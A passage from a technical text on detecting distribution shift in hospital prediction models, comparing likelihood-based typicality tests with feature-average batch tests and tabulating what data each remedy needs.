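The main weakness of tests that use only likelihoods is that they often fail to separate kinds of data with similar likelihoods. In the fourth row, PixelCNN gave letters almost the same distribution of likelihoods as clothing, so the typicality test flagged only 1% of batches of 25. A larger batch helps only if the average likelihood differs. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even with 150 images in each.

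A test on the features can also need far fewer records. A single patient's squared distance doesn't show the direction of the shift, but averaging each feature over the batch before squaring preserves it. For a batch of $M$ patients in which feature $j$ has average $\bar{x}_j$, the statistic $M\sum_j \bar{x}_j^2$ averages 588 for training patients, with a standard deviation of 34.3, and the shift adds $5.88\,M$. A batch of 14 patients is therefore enough for a difference of 2.4 standard deviations, while the likelihood needs 200.

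Testing a group of records also works when individual patients overlap. When the 588 features are copies of 14 signals, no detector can separate individual patients with an AUROC much above 0.60, but the same test on the 14 signals reaches 2.4 standard deviations with a group of about 92 patients.

These calculations assume that every patient in the batch belongs to the new group. If only a tenth do, the average log-likelihood shifts by a tenth as much, and the typicality test needs 100 times as many patients, or 20,000. The test on feature averages needs about 1,400 patients. Nalisnick and colleagues tested only batches of images in which every image came from the same source, so their detection rates do not apply to a hospital where patients from the new group are mixed with familiar ones.

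### From a changed population to a patient

An alarm about a batch does not indicate which predictions to withhold. In the first illustration, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary patients would flag about 14 of the 200 new ones instead of the expected 10, and the other 186 would look ordinary. Withholding all 200 predictions might be unnecessary, since Ulmer and colleagues' mortality predictor worked well on eICU even though eICU differed clearly from its training data.

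The alarm can still prompt a hospital to check its predictor. A batch test needs no outcomes, so the alarm could come before staff notice worse predictions, although the hospital has to wait for enough patients to arrive before testing. A hospital that tested a new batch every week at a 1% false-alarm rate would also expect a false alarm about every two years, and more often if seasonal illnesses changed its mix of patients.

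When a batch triggers an alarm, the hospital can also use it to judge later patients, by training a classifier to distinguish the batch from the training records. In the first illustration, with a batch of 200 patients who all belong to the new group, a linear classifier would reach an AUROC of about 0.92 on future members, compared with 0.55 for the density. If only 20 of the 200 belonged to the group, the classifier's AUROC would be about 0.60.

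### What each remedy requires

The remedies differ in the data they need beyond the features of the training patients, and in whether they can judge a single patient.

| Remedy | Additional data | Judges one patient? | Important change it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-type density model | None | Yes | Many small shifts in the same direction |
| Hybrid energy-based model | Outcomes | Yes | The same shifts, even with an exact density |
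| Mahalanobis score | Outcomes | Yes | Differences that the predictor's internal features do not preserve |
| OutPro | Outcomes | Yes | Differences in variables the forest did not select |
| Classifier trained to recognise a group | Labelled members of that group | Yes | Other groups |
| Batch typicality test | A batch of new patients | No | Groups with an ordinary average likelihood |
| Two-sample test on features | A batch of new patients | No | Groups that form a small part of the batch |

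Outcomes are the easiest of these to obtain, because the hospital already needed them to train its predictor. It can run the Mahalanobis score or OutPro from the first day, alongside a density model of all columns to cover the variables those methods leave out. The hospital can't label members of an unforeseen group until some have arrived and someone has recognised them. A batch test doesn't require anyone to recognise the group, but a hospital that admits two such patients a month would need seven months to collect 14, the number needed in even the most favourable example.
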